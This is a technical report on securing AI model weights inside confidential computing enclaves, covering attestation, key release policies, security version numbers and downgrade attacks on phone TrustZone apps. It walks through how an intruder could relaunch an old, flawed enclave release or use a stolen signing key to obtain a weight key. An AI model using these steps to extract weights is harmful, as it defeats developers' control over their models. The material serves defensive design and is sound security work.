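# Enclave software updates, rollback attacks and security version numbers in the release of model weight keys

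## How an enclave receives a model's weight key, and why its version matters

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, they can fill terabytes. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring or limits, so developers encrypt the weights on disk. But inference, the computation that turns a prompt into an answer, uses the weights, and methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are still too slow for models of this size. Some machine therefore has to hold the weights in readable form, and an intruder or a dishonest administrator may control that machine.

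Confidential computing runs software in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. This is a program or virtual machine whose memory the processor shields from the host's operator and operating system. A model's developer can keep the weights encrypted everywhere else and release the key only to an enclave that proves which software it runs. The developer has to approve each new version of that software before it can get the key, and stop approving old versions with known security flaws. Otherwise an attacker can start an old version and use its flaw to take the key.

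### What an attestation proves

An enclave can shield part of a single process, as Intel's SGX does, or a whole virtual machine, as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do. In each case the host's administrator can start the enclave, stop it, cut its network traffic or send it any input they like. They cannot read its memory, and they cannot attach a debugger unless someone has started the enclave in a debugging mode.

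The program inside an enclave is usually not secret. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the AI security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes an enclave that runs a generic loader, which decrypts a model and runs it. The loader's image, the file from which it starts, contains no keys, because anyone with the file could extract them by reverse engineering. The enclave therefore has to request the model's key from outside after it starts.

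Before releasing a weight key, its holder needs to know what software is requesting it. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash of its initial code and configuration, called the measurement. Changing one byte of the image produces an entirely different hash, so each release has its own measurement. The measurement identifies a release, but nobody can tell from two measurements alone which release is newer or safer.

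An attestation is a hardware-signed statement that contains the measurement and details of the processor's firmware. The chip's manufacturer or the cloud provider certifies the signing key, which stays inside the hardware. A recipient who trusts that certificate can check the signature without trusting the host that relayed the attestation. The check shows which code the enclave started with, but not whether that code is sound.

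A signature does not expire, so someone who recorded a genuine attestation in March could present it again in June. To prevent this, the party checking the attestation first generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it to the enclave. The enclave passes the nonce to the hardware, which includes it in the signed statement. A recorded attestation contains an old nonce and fails the check. Since nobody could have guessed the new nonce beforehand, a statement that contains it must have been signed after the request.

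### How the key reaches the enclave

Operators normally encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a second key, called the key encryption key. The encrypted data key, or wrapped key, is useless on its own, so the operator can store it next to the weights. The key encryption key stays in a key management service, a system built to hold keys and perform a few defined operations with them. This arrangement is practical because the service only has to handle a data key of a few dozen bytes instead of terabytes of weights.

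Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the release of the key roughly as follows.

1. The host copies the encrypted weights into the enclave. At this point neither the host nor the enclave can read them.
2. The enclave opens an encrypted connection to the key management service. Its traffic passes through ordinary programs on the host, which an attacker may control.
3. The enclave sends an attestation that contains a temporary public key. The matching private key exists only in the enclave's shielded memory. The enclave sends the wrapped data key as well.
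4. The service verifies the attestation and applies the key policy, the rule that decides which attested enclaves may have the weight key.
5. If the policy accepts the enclave, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it again under the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

This sequence doesn't use a nonce. The temporary key provides some of the same protection against replay, because someone who replays a recorded attestation gets back a data key that only the original enclave can decrypt, as long as the enclave's private key stays secret. If that private key leaks, an attacker can reuse the recorded attestation to obtain the data key until the policy changes. A nonce would prevent this by making each attestation valid only once, so it seems sensible to use both.

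With this design, reading the weights depends on having permission in the key policy rather than holding the key. This is an improvement, because an operator can change a policy in minutes but can't take back a copied key. However, anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model, so the location of the key management service matters.

A cloud provider's key service is the convenient choice, and some of these services can already check enclave attestations. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted weights and edit the policy to grant themselves access. The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, but must then build the key storage and the attestation check, both of which are hard to get right. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this option eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That claim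 looks too strong, since the developer's machine has administrators too. A third option is to run the key service inside an enclave, so that the key never exists outside one. The key service is then also enclave software with releases and flaws, so everything said below about old versions applies to it too.

It is hard to tell from public sources how much of this anyone runs in production. Anthropic's post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small trusted loader on a separate virtual machine and a keyserver that checks its boot measurements before releasing keys. Anthropic calls the work early and doesn't promise when or whether it will become a product. NVIDIA now publishes a reference architecture based on the same idea. The model arrives encrypted at a customer's own data centre, and the workload can read the weights in protected memory only after a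 key-release service verifies the attestation.

With Anthropic's loader, most of the inference software stays outside the trusted part of the system, where engineers can change it often without affecting the confidentiality of the weights. Only the loader needs the key, so keeping the loader small and stable means fewer releases to approve and, later, to withdraw. The loader accepts programs for the accelerator (the chip that does the model's arithmetic) if Anthropic's build server has signed them. The signature shows that several engineers reviewed the code, but not that the code is current, because a program signed a year ago still has a valid signature.

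### Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave

Consider an invented operator that serves a model from 1,000 servers, each running the same enclave software. There have been four releases.

| Release | What changed | Can it leak weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First release | Yes, through a flaw nobody had noticed |
| 1.1 | New features | Yes, same flaw |
| 1.2 | Fixes the flaw | Not through this flaw |
| 1.3 | New features only | Not through this flaw |

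The flaw could be a bug in how the program parses its input, which would let someone run code inside the enclave by sending a malformed message. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list such bugs among the risks of enclave programs. They add that the enclave's clients for the key service and for encrypted connections can also have these bugs, which an attacker on the host could exploit by impersonating the server.

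The operator finds the bug, ships 1.2, then 1.3, and moves all 1,000 servers to 1.3. Meanwhile, an intruder has taken over one of the servers, and stops 1.3 there and starts 1.1 from a saved copy. The hardware measures 1.1 and signs an accurate attestation. The key policy still lists 1.1 because nobody removed it, so the service returns the data key. The intruder then sends the malformed message, gets code running inside the enclave and copies out the data key.

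The intruder has not forged anything or broken any encryption. A nonce doesn't prevent the attack, because the attestation is fresh. The fleet update doesn't prevent it either, because it changed the software the operator runs but not which software the key service accepts. With the data key, the intruder can decrypt a stolen copy of the weights on any computer. The loss is permanent, because re-encrypting the operator's own copy under a new key doesn't affect the stolen one.

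Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". They warn that if a decommissioned enclave keeps its access to decryption, an attacker can use it to run arbitrary code with access to the decrypted model. They say the result could be devastating, but they report no case of anyone doing this to model weights. They recommend removing the old enclave's access, with extra care if it was retired because of a security flaw. They don't explain how an operator should do this across a large fleet without locking out its own servers.

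Besides a working exploit for the flaw, the attacker needs four things:

- **Control of a host** with genuine enclave hardware and a route to the key service. The 2025 paper's threat model grants this from the start: the attacker controls everything outside the enclave. In a deployment like NVIDIA's no break-in is necessary, since the customer owns the hosts.
- **The old image.** This is often easy to get. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the source code open to audit by all parties, and they recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the source gets the same file bit for bit. Both are good practice, and both mean that outsiders may be able to recreate release 1.1 long after the operator has deleted it.
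- **The encrypted weights**, with the wrapped data key. The threat model again assumes that the attacker can reach the storage. The encryption exists precisely so that a theft from storage does no immediate harm.
- **A key policy that still accepts the image.**

The operator can make the first three harder to obtain, but a design that depends on withholding them defeats the purpose of using an enclave. Only the policy is entirely the operator's decision. Finding an exploit is also easier than it sounds, because a published fix shows attackers where to look. RAND, the American research organisation, notes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that attackers have exploited some flaws in network products within days of the patch.

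### Rollback attacks and two things that resemble them

In a rollback attack, which many authors call a downgrade attack, an attacker runs an old, validly signed version of software to exploit its flaws. RAND uses "downgrade attack" for forcing a connection onto an older software version with a well-known hole. It says such holes stay open because vendors immediately lose revenue and receive complaints when they cut off out-of-date devices, but usually not when they leave everyone else exposed. An operator with 40 servers stuck on release 1.1 would have a similar incentive to keep allowing that release.

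A state rollback restores old data without changing the software. Suppose the operator removed version 1.1 from the key policy on Tuesday. An intruder who can restore Monday's copy of the policy puts 1.1 back on the list. Even if the key service is running its newest release, free of known bugs, it will follow the old policy and accept 1.1. A state rollback can thus enable a rollback attack, and a defence that checks only software versions will miss it.

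An operator may also choose to return to the previous release. If release 1.3 crashes under load, for example, the on-call engineer puts 1.2 back. Engineers call this a rollback too, and it is ordinary good practice. Returning to 1.2 doesn't weaken security, because 1.3 only added features, but going back to 1.1 would reintroduce the leak that 1.2 fixed.

Accepting only the newest release is therefore a poor key policy. It would block the intruder with 1.1, but also the engineer with 1.2, probably in the middle of an outage. The policy has to distinguish 1.1 from 1.2 while treating 1.2 and 1.3 as equivalent. Measurements cannot show this distinction, and release numbers change for new features as well as fixes, so signers assign a separate security version number that they raise only when they fix a security flaw.

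### What RAND asks of enclave code, and what later documents add

RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights. Level 4 is meant to stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many state-sponsored groups, and level 5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At level 4, RAND calls for confidential computing, when available, under three conditions. The enclave must be protected against physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the enclave and stay there, and the enclave may run only "prespecified and audited signed code" that decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs only the model's response. Level 5 includes all of level 4's requirements. For one of its two storage options, a specialised device that never lets the weights out, RAND also wants limits on inference and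 fine-tuning built into the hardware, so that they don't depend on signed code alone.

Release 1.1 meets RAND's condition on enclave code as written. The operator specified the release in advance, auditors reviewed it and missed the bug, and it was signed with the release key. All of that stays true after the bug is discovered, so the release still meets the condition. The condition describes how a release comes to be trusted but has no provision for ending that trust.

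Other RAND recommendations come closer. Level 4 includes a list of applications allowed to run on devices with access, and the security team is meant to keep removing any that look insecure. Level 4 also inherits rules from lower levels that set deadlines for security updates and deny access to systems that miss them. An operator could reasonably extend both sets of rules to enclave images. But they cover what runs on the organisation's devices, and in the attack above the intruder decides what runs, so the check has to be part of releasing the key.

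RAND's weight requirement appears to stand two years later. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's July follow-up, covers a different asset, the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. The hardware has changed more since 2024, when RAND judged confidential computing on graphics processors (GPUs) nascent and possibly not ready for production. VentureBeat reported that at the start of 2026 NVIDIA announced a rack-scale system that encrypts the links between 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors.

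*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a successor to RAND's code requirement. It is a preliminary draft from March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories on RAND's level 5. The draft uses "Weight Enclave" differently from this report, to mean a network within a single building that is cut off from the outside. Inside that network, it forbids all software except what the organisation has vetted, tested and signed. It also covers a lower level of the system than RAND's wording does, requiring the AI accelerators themselves to verify a signature on every piece of code before running it, including the small binaries that carry out individual operations.

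Both controls again rely on signatures, which release 1.1 has, and neither sets a minimum version. However, the draft reproduces a clause from the US government's standard catalogue of security controls requiring organisations to review and update their lists of authorised software. According to the accompanying discussion, these lists can name specific versions. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation decide how often to review its list.

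## Identifying a release and numbering its security version

An attestation can identify software by its measurement, its signer, a product number and a security version number (SVN). The hardware computes the measurement from the code and can verify who signed it. It can't verify the product number or the SVN, which the signer chooses. A key service that relies on an SVN therefore trusts the signer to number releases correctly.

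### The four identifiers on Intel SGX

Intel's SGX has all four. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes how the processor fills them in. MRENCLAVE, the measurement, is a SHA-256 hash of a log of everything that happened while the enclave was loaded, including each memory page's contents, position and security flags. MRSIGNER is a hash of the signer's public key.

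Before shipping a release, the developer signs a certificate that contains the expected MRENCLAVE, the developer's public key, the product number and the SVN. When someone starts the enclave, the processor checks the signature using the public key in the certificate and compares the MRENCLAVE it measured with the expected one. If both checks pass, it stores the hash of the public key in MRSIGNER. An attacker can do the same with their own signing key, and Intel's developer guide warns that "anyone may load an enclave". The attacker's enclave will have a different MRSIGNER, but this protects a model weight key only if the key service checks that MRSIGNER matches the value it expects.

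The product number (ISVPRODID) and the SVN (ISVSVN) are 16 bits each. The product number matters because one signer may sign several programs, and SVNs are comparable only within one product. Suppose an operator uses the same signing key for its model loader and for a diagnostic tool that prints the contents of memory, and the tool has reached SVN 7. Under a policy that accepts any program from this signer with an SVN of at least 2, the tool would receive the weight key.

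The processor copies the SVN from the certificate into the attestation. Since the SVN is not part of MRENCLAVE, the developer can sign the same file twice, once with SVN 1 and once with SVN 2, and both copies will have the same measurement. This is useful when a release needs a new number but no new code. But if an engineer mistakenly signs a vulnerable release with the fixed release's number, the mistake is hard to undo, because the certificate remains valid and anyone who kept a copy can use it. The operator then has to block that specific measurement or move every good release to a higher number.

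SGX has two other version fields that are easy to confuse with ISVSVN. CPUSVN describes the processor's microcode and is part of the platform version. According to Intel's processor manual, it isn't an integer, and software can't compare two values arithmetically. The other field belongs to a configuration value that Intel added later. Fortanix's *Upcoming Intel® SGX Features Explained* describes this value as a 64-byte identifier with its own SVN, which the enclave signature does not cover. Because the signer makes no claim about this SVN, it cannot replace ISVSVN.

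### The same identifiers on AMD, AWS and Intel TDX

The platforms that protect whole virtual machines differ in how much of this they offer.

| Platform | Exact code | Signer | Product | SVN of the enclave software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | MRENCLAVE | MRSIGNER | ISVPRODID | ISVSVN, 16 bits |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Launch measurement | Hash of the key that signed the ID block | FAMILY_ID and IMAGE_ID | Guest SVN, 32 bits |
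| AWS Nitro Enclaves | PCR0, with PCR1 and PCR2 for parts of the image | PCR8 | None | None |
| Intel TDX | MRTD and four runtime registers | None | None | None |

*Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) explains that the signed report on SEV-SNP always contains the measurement, the guest's launch policy, a chip identifier and the platform version. The signer's identity is optional. Whoever starts the virtual machine can supply an ID block, a small signed structure that contains the expected measurement, the family and image identifiers and the guest SVN. AMD's firmware refuses to finish the launch if the signature or the measurement is wrong. Otherwise it copies the identifiers and the SVN into the report, together with a hash of the signing key. A host can also start the same image without an ID block, which leaves these fields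 as zero. A policy that relies on the guest SVN must therefore also require the right signing key.

AWS Nitro Enclaves use numbered registers called PCRs. PCR0 is a hash of the whole enclave image, PCR1 covers the kernel and the first files it loads, and PCR2 covers the application. PCR8 is a hash of the certificate that signed the image. Nitro has no SVN, but an operator could get a similar effect by switching to a new signing certificate whenever it fixes a security flaw. PCR8 would then change only with each fix, and the policy could list the certificates it still accepts.

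Intel TDX offers the least support for numbering versions of guest software. MRTD is the measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, and four runtime registers (RTMRs) record what it loads afterwards. The host fills in three other fields, for the owner's identity and configuration, when it creates the virtual machine, so an attacker who controls the host could put a false version number in them. The SVNs in a TDX attestation are those of the processor's firmware and Intel's own TDX software.

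On Nitro and TDX, therefore, a release's SVN must come from somewhere else. The signer can publish a signed list that gives the SVN for each measurement, and the key service can look up the measurement it receives. The signer can correct a mistake by issuing a new list, which is an advantage over putting the number inside a certificate. However, an attacker who can restore the old list can undo the correction, which is a state rollback.

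### Numbering the four releases

The invented operator from the previous section would number its releases like this:

| Release | What changed | SVN |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First release | 1 |
| 1.1 | New features | 1 |
| 1.2 | Fixes the leak | 2 |
| 1.3 | New features only | 2 |

Intel's manual defines the SVN as independent of the functional version and "intended to specify security equivalence". Several releases can share an SVN if they have the same security properties. Release 1.1 changed more for users than 1.2 did, but it did not fix the leak, so its SVN stays at 1.

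Release 1.3 doesn't get SVN 3 because it contains no security fix. If it had that number, an engineer raising the minimum version would probably choose 3, the highest in use. The key service would then refuse 1.2, the operator's fallback, without any gain in security. On SGX, an unnecessary increase can cause trouble even if the minimum stays the same, because an enclave can derive storage keys for its own SVN or a lower one, but not for a higher one. Release 1.2 might therefore be unable to read a sealed key that 1.3 had stored.

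### When to raise the number

The basic rule is to raise the SVN in the same build that fixes a security flaw. For this operator, a security flaw is anything that could expose the weights or their key, or let someone run their own code inside the enclave.

An operator may need a new SVN because of a flaw in a library, even if its own code hasn't changed. In October 2021, Intel (2021) disclosed a high-severity flaw in its SGX software development kit, the set of tools and libraries that developers use to build enclaves. Updating the kit on a build machine doesn't fix enclaves that developers have already shipped, so Intel recommended giving enclaves built with the new version a higher ISVSVN. In an advisory for an earlier flaw in the kit, Intel told developers to recompile the enclave, reissue the application and increase the ISVSVN.

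Whether to raise the SVN for a small flaw is a matter of judgement. Intel told developers only to "consider increasing" the number for a flaw it scored at 2.5 out of 10. For a weight key, it seems better to raise it in doubtful cases. On a platform with a key service, a higher SVN doesn't lock anyone out until somebody raises the minimum, which the operator can decide separately. But if a fix goes out under the old number, the operator can't use the SVN to refuse the old release.

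Suppose the operator had shipped 1.2 with SVN 1. All four releases might then have SVN 1, and no minimum could refuse 1.1 and still accept 1.2. Customers and auditors also could not tell from the attestations that a fix existed. The operator could correct this on SGX and SEV-SNP by signing the unchanged 1.2 again with SVN 2, but the newly signed copy would have to reach every server before the minimum could go up.

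Correct numbering doesn't help with flaws that nobody has found yet. When researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks in 2018, Intel told developers that applications using SGX were vulnerable until they applied mitigations. One variant required mitigation in software because a microcode update couldn't provide it. Enclaves that already had the highest SVN of their product were as exposed as the rest. A high SVN means the release has the fixes its signer knew about, so the signer has to keep looking for flaws after release.

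A late discovery may also affect only some of the releases that share a number. Suppose someone finds that the new features in 1.3 introduced a second leak. Releases 1.2 and 1.3 both have SVN 2, but only 1.2 is safe. The operator fixes the leak in 1.4, gives it SVN 3 and raises the minimum to 3, which blocks both 1.2 and 1.3. If the operator wants to keep 1.2 as a fallback, it can sign the same code again with SVN 3.

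### Two branches and one number

SVNs work well as long as each release contains all the fixes in the previous one. This condition fails when an operator maintains two branches of the software at once.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 servers can't run 1.2 because of an old driver. The operator backports the fix, which means applying the fix from 1.2 to 1.1, and ships the result as 1.1.1. Release 1.1.1 closes the leak, so it gets SVN 2, although its release number is lower than 1.2's. A minimum SVN of 2 still works, because it allows 1.1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and excludes 1.0 and 1.1.

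Some months later, auditors find two more flaws in the code that both branches share, one in the client that talks to the key service and the other in the library for encrypted connections. The team on the old branch fixes the client first and ships 1.1.2, while the main team fixes the library first and ships 1.4.

| Release | Original leak | Client flaw | Library flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 | Fixed | Open | Open |
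| 1.1.2 | Fixed | Fixed | Open |
| 1.4 | Fixed | Open | Fixed |

Neither 1.1.2 nor 1.4 is at least as secure as the other. If both get SVN 3, a minimum of 3 accepts both remaining flaws. If 1.1.2 gets 3 and 1.4 gets 4, a minimum of 4 refuses 1.1.2 but still accepts the client flaw in 1.4. If the numbers are swapped, a minimum of 4 refuses 1.4 but still accepts the flaw in 1.1.2.

No choice of integers can avoid this, because integers are totally ordered and sets of fixes are only partially ordered. Every release that passes a minimum of 4 also passes a minimum of 3, so the groups of releases that different minimums accept are always nested. The releases without the client flaw and the releases without the library flaw aren't nested, because each group contains a release that the other lacks.

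One solution is to number the fixes instead of the releases. The operator numbers the client fix 3 and the library fix 4 on both branches. A release may have SVN *n* only if it contains every fix up to *n*. So 1.1.2 gets 3, but 1.4 stays at 2 because it has the library fix without the client fix. Once each team has ported the other's fix, 1.1.3 and 1.4.1 both get 4. A branch that never had a flaw counts as fixed, though its current release must be re-signed with the new number.

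Under this rule, a minimum of 3 excludes the client flaw. It also excludes 1.4, which may be running on 960 servers by then. The operator would have to finish and deploy 1.4.1 before raising the minimum, and an attacker could still use the client flaw until then.

The operator could also give each branch its own product number, with a separate series of SVNs and a separate minimum. This avoids the ordering problem, but the policy is longer and the operator must maintain two minimums. Keeping separate counters under one product number would be a mistake. The old branch's team might then fix an unrelated bug in 1.1, take the next free number on their branch, 2, and ship a release that passes the minimum with the original leak still open. With only 40 servers involved, replacing the driver and closing the branch may well be cheaper than any of this.

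### How phone makers have used version numbers

The best evidence on how signers behave comes from Android phones. Many ARM processors have a protected mode called TrustZone. It runs small signed programs, known as trusted apps, that handle fingerprints, PINs and the keys for copy-protected films. Android stores the app files in ordinary storage and passes them to TrustZone when they are needed. An attacker who has taken over Android can therefore substitute an old trusted app, much as the intruder in the previous section started release 1.1 from a saved copy.

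Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Downgrade Attack on TrustZone*, tried this on a Google Nexus 5, a Nexus 6, a Samsung Galaxy S7 and a Huawei Mate 9. They gained administrator rights, replaced the current trusted apps with files from an older system image, and used the phones as normal. All four phones loaded the old apps. On the Nexus 6, they restored an old version of an app with a flaw that Google had since fixed, and a public exploit for that flaw worked again. On the Nexus 5, they could also downgrade the TrustZone operating system and the bootloader.

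Qualcomm, which made some of these systems, already had a version field in its signed images, but Chen and colleagues found that most images had it set to 0. The vendors objected that fixing old devices would take too many resources, that an attacker also needs other flaws, and that users may want to downgrade. Chen and colleagues report that Samsung supported the fix from the Galaxy S8 onwards. Their sample of four phones is small, and they say they didn't test thoroughly across the market.

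In a later and much larger study, *Spill the TeA* (2024), Busch, Mao and Payer collected 1,330 firmware images for 51 phone models from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Transsion, which together had over 65% of the Android market. They grouped each vendor's phones by chip supplier and tried to cover at least two years of updates for each phone. The images contained 35,541 copies of 293 distinct trusted apps.

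On a phone with rollback protection, the software that loads trusted apps compares the version number in an app's signed header with the highest number the phone has stored for that app. If the app's number is lower, the software refuses to load it. If the number is equal or higher, the software loads the app, and it stores a higher number as the new minimum. The minimum therefore rises automatically, but only if the vendor has raised the number in the app.

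Busch and colleagues worked out the header formats and extracted each app's number over time. Where vendors hadn't published a format, they reverse engineered it. They collected 37 publicly known flaws from conference talks, blogs and vendors' bulletins, and matched them to the apps by hand. They counted an app as exposed from the day a flaw became public until the vendor raised the app's number.

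They found 190 increases, all on Samsung phones, and only 22 of these blocked an app with one of the known flaws. On the newest firmware, 265 vulnerable apps could still be loaded, spread over 29 of the 51 phones. Most of the 35,541 apps were copies of the same program in successive images and had no known flaw to fix, so the figure of 190 is not as bad as it sounds. The count of 29 phones is more informative, and the true number may be higher because the study could cover only published flaws.

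They also loaded 21 apps with known flaws on a Samsung S9, a Samsung S10 and a Xiaomi Redmi 9A, all running the latest firmware, and crashed 15 by triggering the flaw. On the S10 and the Redmi, they then took control of a trusted app's execution. Samsung had raised the security version number after a fix for only one of the apps they tried, and that app wouldn't load, so the mechanism works when the vendor uses it. Samsung supposedly supported this mechanism from the S8 onward, but the S9, released a year later, still loaded all five vulnerable apps they tried.

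Several of the failures have close parallels in enclave software:

- **A fix without a new number.** In 2020 Samsung had a flaw in the copy-protection app that its A10 and S10 phones shared. It fixed the app on both phones but raised the number only on the A10. The old app still loads on the S10.
- **No field for a number.** One of the TrustZone systems on Xiaomi phones, BeanPod, has no version number in its app format. Nitro and TDX have the same gap for enclave software, though there the key service can keep the numbers itself.
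- **A discontinued program.** Xiaomi dropped a vulnerable video decoder app in 2022, and the phone will still load the 2021 version. When a vendor retires a program, there is no fixed release to take a higher number, so somebody has to block the old one explicitly.

The A10 case also shows how raising a version number can help an attacker. Version numbers are readable in the app's header, and an increase suggests that the previous version had a serious flaw. Anyone who noticed the increase on the A10 could look for the same flaw on the S10. Busch and colleagues therefore recommend raising the number on every affected product before the flaw becomes public. When Samsung raised a number to block a flawed app, the update came an average of 99 days after the flaw was published. The average was 0 days on older Samsung phones with a TrustZone system called Kinibi, and 245 days on later phones with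 Samsung's own chip and TrustZone system.

On the Galaxy S21 and S22, Samsung raises the numbers routinely, even when it has no flaw to fix. This makes it harder to guess which updates matter, but it also means that two releases with different numbers may be equally secure. A phone maker can accept this more easily than the invented operator, which wants 1.2 available as a fallback. On the Pixel 6 and later phones, Google avoids numbering trusted apps separately by shipping them inside one signed firmware image. Anthropic's loader design is closer to that of the older phones, because it accepts many separately signed accelerator programs, and each would need its own version number for the loader to refuse outdated copies.

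Vendors have made uneven progress since the study. Samsung told Busch and colleagues that it applies rollback protection to models released after the Galaxy S22, and that the fix can't be applied to the older phones they had reported. The other vendors they contacted hadn't replied by publication. In December 2025 members of the same group returned to Xiaomi phones with an attack on the Redmi Note 11S, described in *Not To Be Trusted*. MediaTek, the chip supplier, had promptly fixed a flaw in a trusted app that installs keys, but the phone still loaded the old version because the app has no rollback protection. Starting from the old flaw, the researchers used others to take over all of TrustZone and made the phone accept any PIN.

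Phone makers have a harder job than an AI developer with a single loader because they combine apps from several suppliers across dozens of phone models. But a phone raises its own minimum security version after loading software with a higher number, while a key service's minimum changes only when someone updates the policy.

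## Choosing which releases the key policy accepts

A key policy can accept only software whose exact measurement it lists, every release by a given signer, or a signer's releases from a minimum version upwards. Under any of these policies, the invented operator's current release, 1.3, would receive the weight key. The policies differ in how much work each update takes, what happens to old releases if nobody does that work, and what a thief could do with the signing key.

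### A list, a signer or a minimum

If the policy lists exact measurements, the key service releases the key only when the attested measurement matches one of them. Someone with permission to edit the policy must add each new release before any server can use it, even if the release only rewords an error message. Over its four releases, the operator would have to add four measurements and then delete those of 1.0 and 1.1.

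If the operator forgets to add a release to the list, it finds out quickly, because the first server to start 1.3 gets no key and can't serve the model. Forgetting to delete release 1.1 causes no visible failure, because none of the operator's own servers use it. By default, an exact list excludes only releases that nobody ever approved, so the service goes on accepting 1.1 until somebody deletes the entry.

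A signer-only policy doesn't need editing when the software is updated. Once the build server signs release 1.3, any server that runs it can get the key. But the operator can't use the policy to refuse a single release. Releases 1.1 and 1.3 have the same signer, so to exclude 1.1, the operator would have to switch to a new signing key and re-sign every release it wants to keep.

The third policy requires the right signer and an SVN at or above a minimum. New releases pass without a policy edit if their SVN is high enough. After a security fix, someone has to raise the minimum, and that one edit excludes every older release. If nobody raises it, the vulnerable releases still get the key.

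CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, written for firmware, gives the example of a device that runs version 10 with a minimum of 7 and so still accepts versions 7 to 9. The deployer decides when to raise the minimum, which is stored on the device in fuses that nobody can reset. The minimum in a key policy is a number in a file, so anyone with permission to edit the policy can lower it, including an operator correcting a mistake or an intruder who has gained that permission.

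### The rollback attack under each policy

When the intruder starts 1.1 from a saved copy on one of the operator's servers, the attestation contains the measurement of 1.1, the hash of the operator's signing key and an SVN of 1. The key policy determines whether 1.1 receives the key.

| Key policy | 1.1, started by the intruder | 1.2, the fallback | 1.3, the current release |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all four releases | Key released | Key released | Key released |
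| Same list without 1.0 and 1.1 | Refused | Key released | Key released |
| Signer only | Key released | Key released | Key released |
| Signer and a minimum of 1 | Key released | Key released | Key released |
| Signer and a minimum of 2 | Refused | Key released | Key released |

The shortened list and the minimum SVN of 2 give the same results here, and both require somebody to edit the policy. They would differ if the operator's records were incomplete. Suppose an engineer once built a variant of 1.1 for a single rack, with SVN 1, and added it to the list. Someone who later deletes 1.0 and 1.1 could easily overlook the variant, but a minimum SVN of 2 excludes it.

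The list works better when a flaw affects only the newer of two releases with the same SVN. If 1.3 turns out to have a leak that 1.2 doesn't, the operator can delete 1.3's entry and keep 1.2 without signing it again. A list also avoids the problem of ordering fixes on two branches, because it doesn't order releases at all.

### What a stolen signing key is worth

An attacker who has the operator's signing key doesn't need an old release or a flaw. If the key policy checks only the signer, they can write a program that requests the weight key and sends it to them, sign it as the operator, and run it on any suitable host they control. The program passes the signer check, so the key service releases the key.

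A minimum version doesn't stop an attacker who can sign releases, because the signer chooses the SVN. The SGX field has 16 bits, so a malicious program with SVN 65,535 passes every minimum the operator could set. The operator has to create a new signing key, sign its good releases again, distribute them and replace the signer in the policy. The malicious program will keep getting the weight key until the policy changes.

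If the key policy accepts only an exact list of measurements, the service refuses a program that an attacker signs with a stolen release key, because nobody approved its measurement. This protection disappears if the same key can also approve entries on the list. On Nitro and TDX, the SVN may come from a signed list of measurements, and it would be a mistake to sign that list with the key that signs releases. The attacker may not need to steal the key if they can get the build server to sign a program for them.

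### What existing systems can express

The choice also depends on what the key service can compare. Of the four systems below, two are cloud key services and two set a minimum outside the key service.

| System | How it identifies a release | Can it express a minimum SVN? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Key Vault, for SGX enclaves | Signer, measurement or both | Yes in the grammar, but Microsoft's documentation conflicts on whether the service supports it |
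| AWS KMS, for Nitro Enclaves | Measurement registers, including one for the signer | No |
| Azure confidential containers | Hash of a container policy | Yes, inside the container policy |
| CoRIM | Reference values from the software's supplier | Yes |

The fragments that follow omit the conditions on processor firmware and debugging mode that a complete policy also needs.

**Azure Key Vault.** Key Vault relies on a separate service, Azure Attestation, to check the hardware's attestation and issue a signed token that lists the attestation's contents as named claims. The key policy specifies the trusted attestation service, called the authority, and the claims the token must contain.

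There are three policies for SGX in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing*. The first checks a single claim, the signer:

```json
{ "claim": "x-ms-sgx-mrsigner", "equals": "9fa48b16..." }
```

An operator who copied this would have a policy that checks only the signer, and release 1.1 could get the key for as long as the policy stayed in place. A diagnostic tool from the same signer could get it too, since the policy doesn't check the product number.

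The second example adds an exact measurement, and the third adds an SVN to both. With the measurement left out, the third is a signer-plus-minimum policy:

```json
"allOf": [
  { "claim": "x-ms-sgx-mrsigner", "equals": "9fa48b16..." },
  { "claim": "x-ms-sgx-svn", "greater": 1 }
]
```

`allOf` means that every condition must hold. Since SVNs are integers, "greater than 1" means 2 or higher. An engineer who mistook the number for the minimum and wrote 2 would lock out both 1.2 and 1.3.

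It isn't clear that this works. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* includes `greater` and `greaterOrEquals` in the formal grammar, but the text below it allows only `equals` "in the first iteration". Microsoft repeats the restriction in its guide to key release for confidential virtual machines. The published example is weak evidence against these two statements, because its measurement contains letters that don't occur in hexadecimal and so it can't have run successfully as printed.

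An operator can test whether Key Vault enforces the SVN condition by requesting the key from an enclave with SVN 1 and confirming that the request fails. The test is necessary because Key Vault might save the policy but ignore the condition, in which case everything would appear to work. The operator would notice immediately if Key Vault instead rejected the policy when someone tried to save it, or refused every enclave afterwards.

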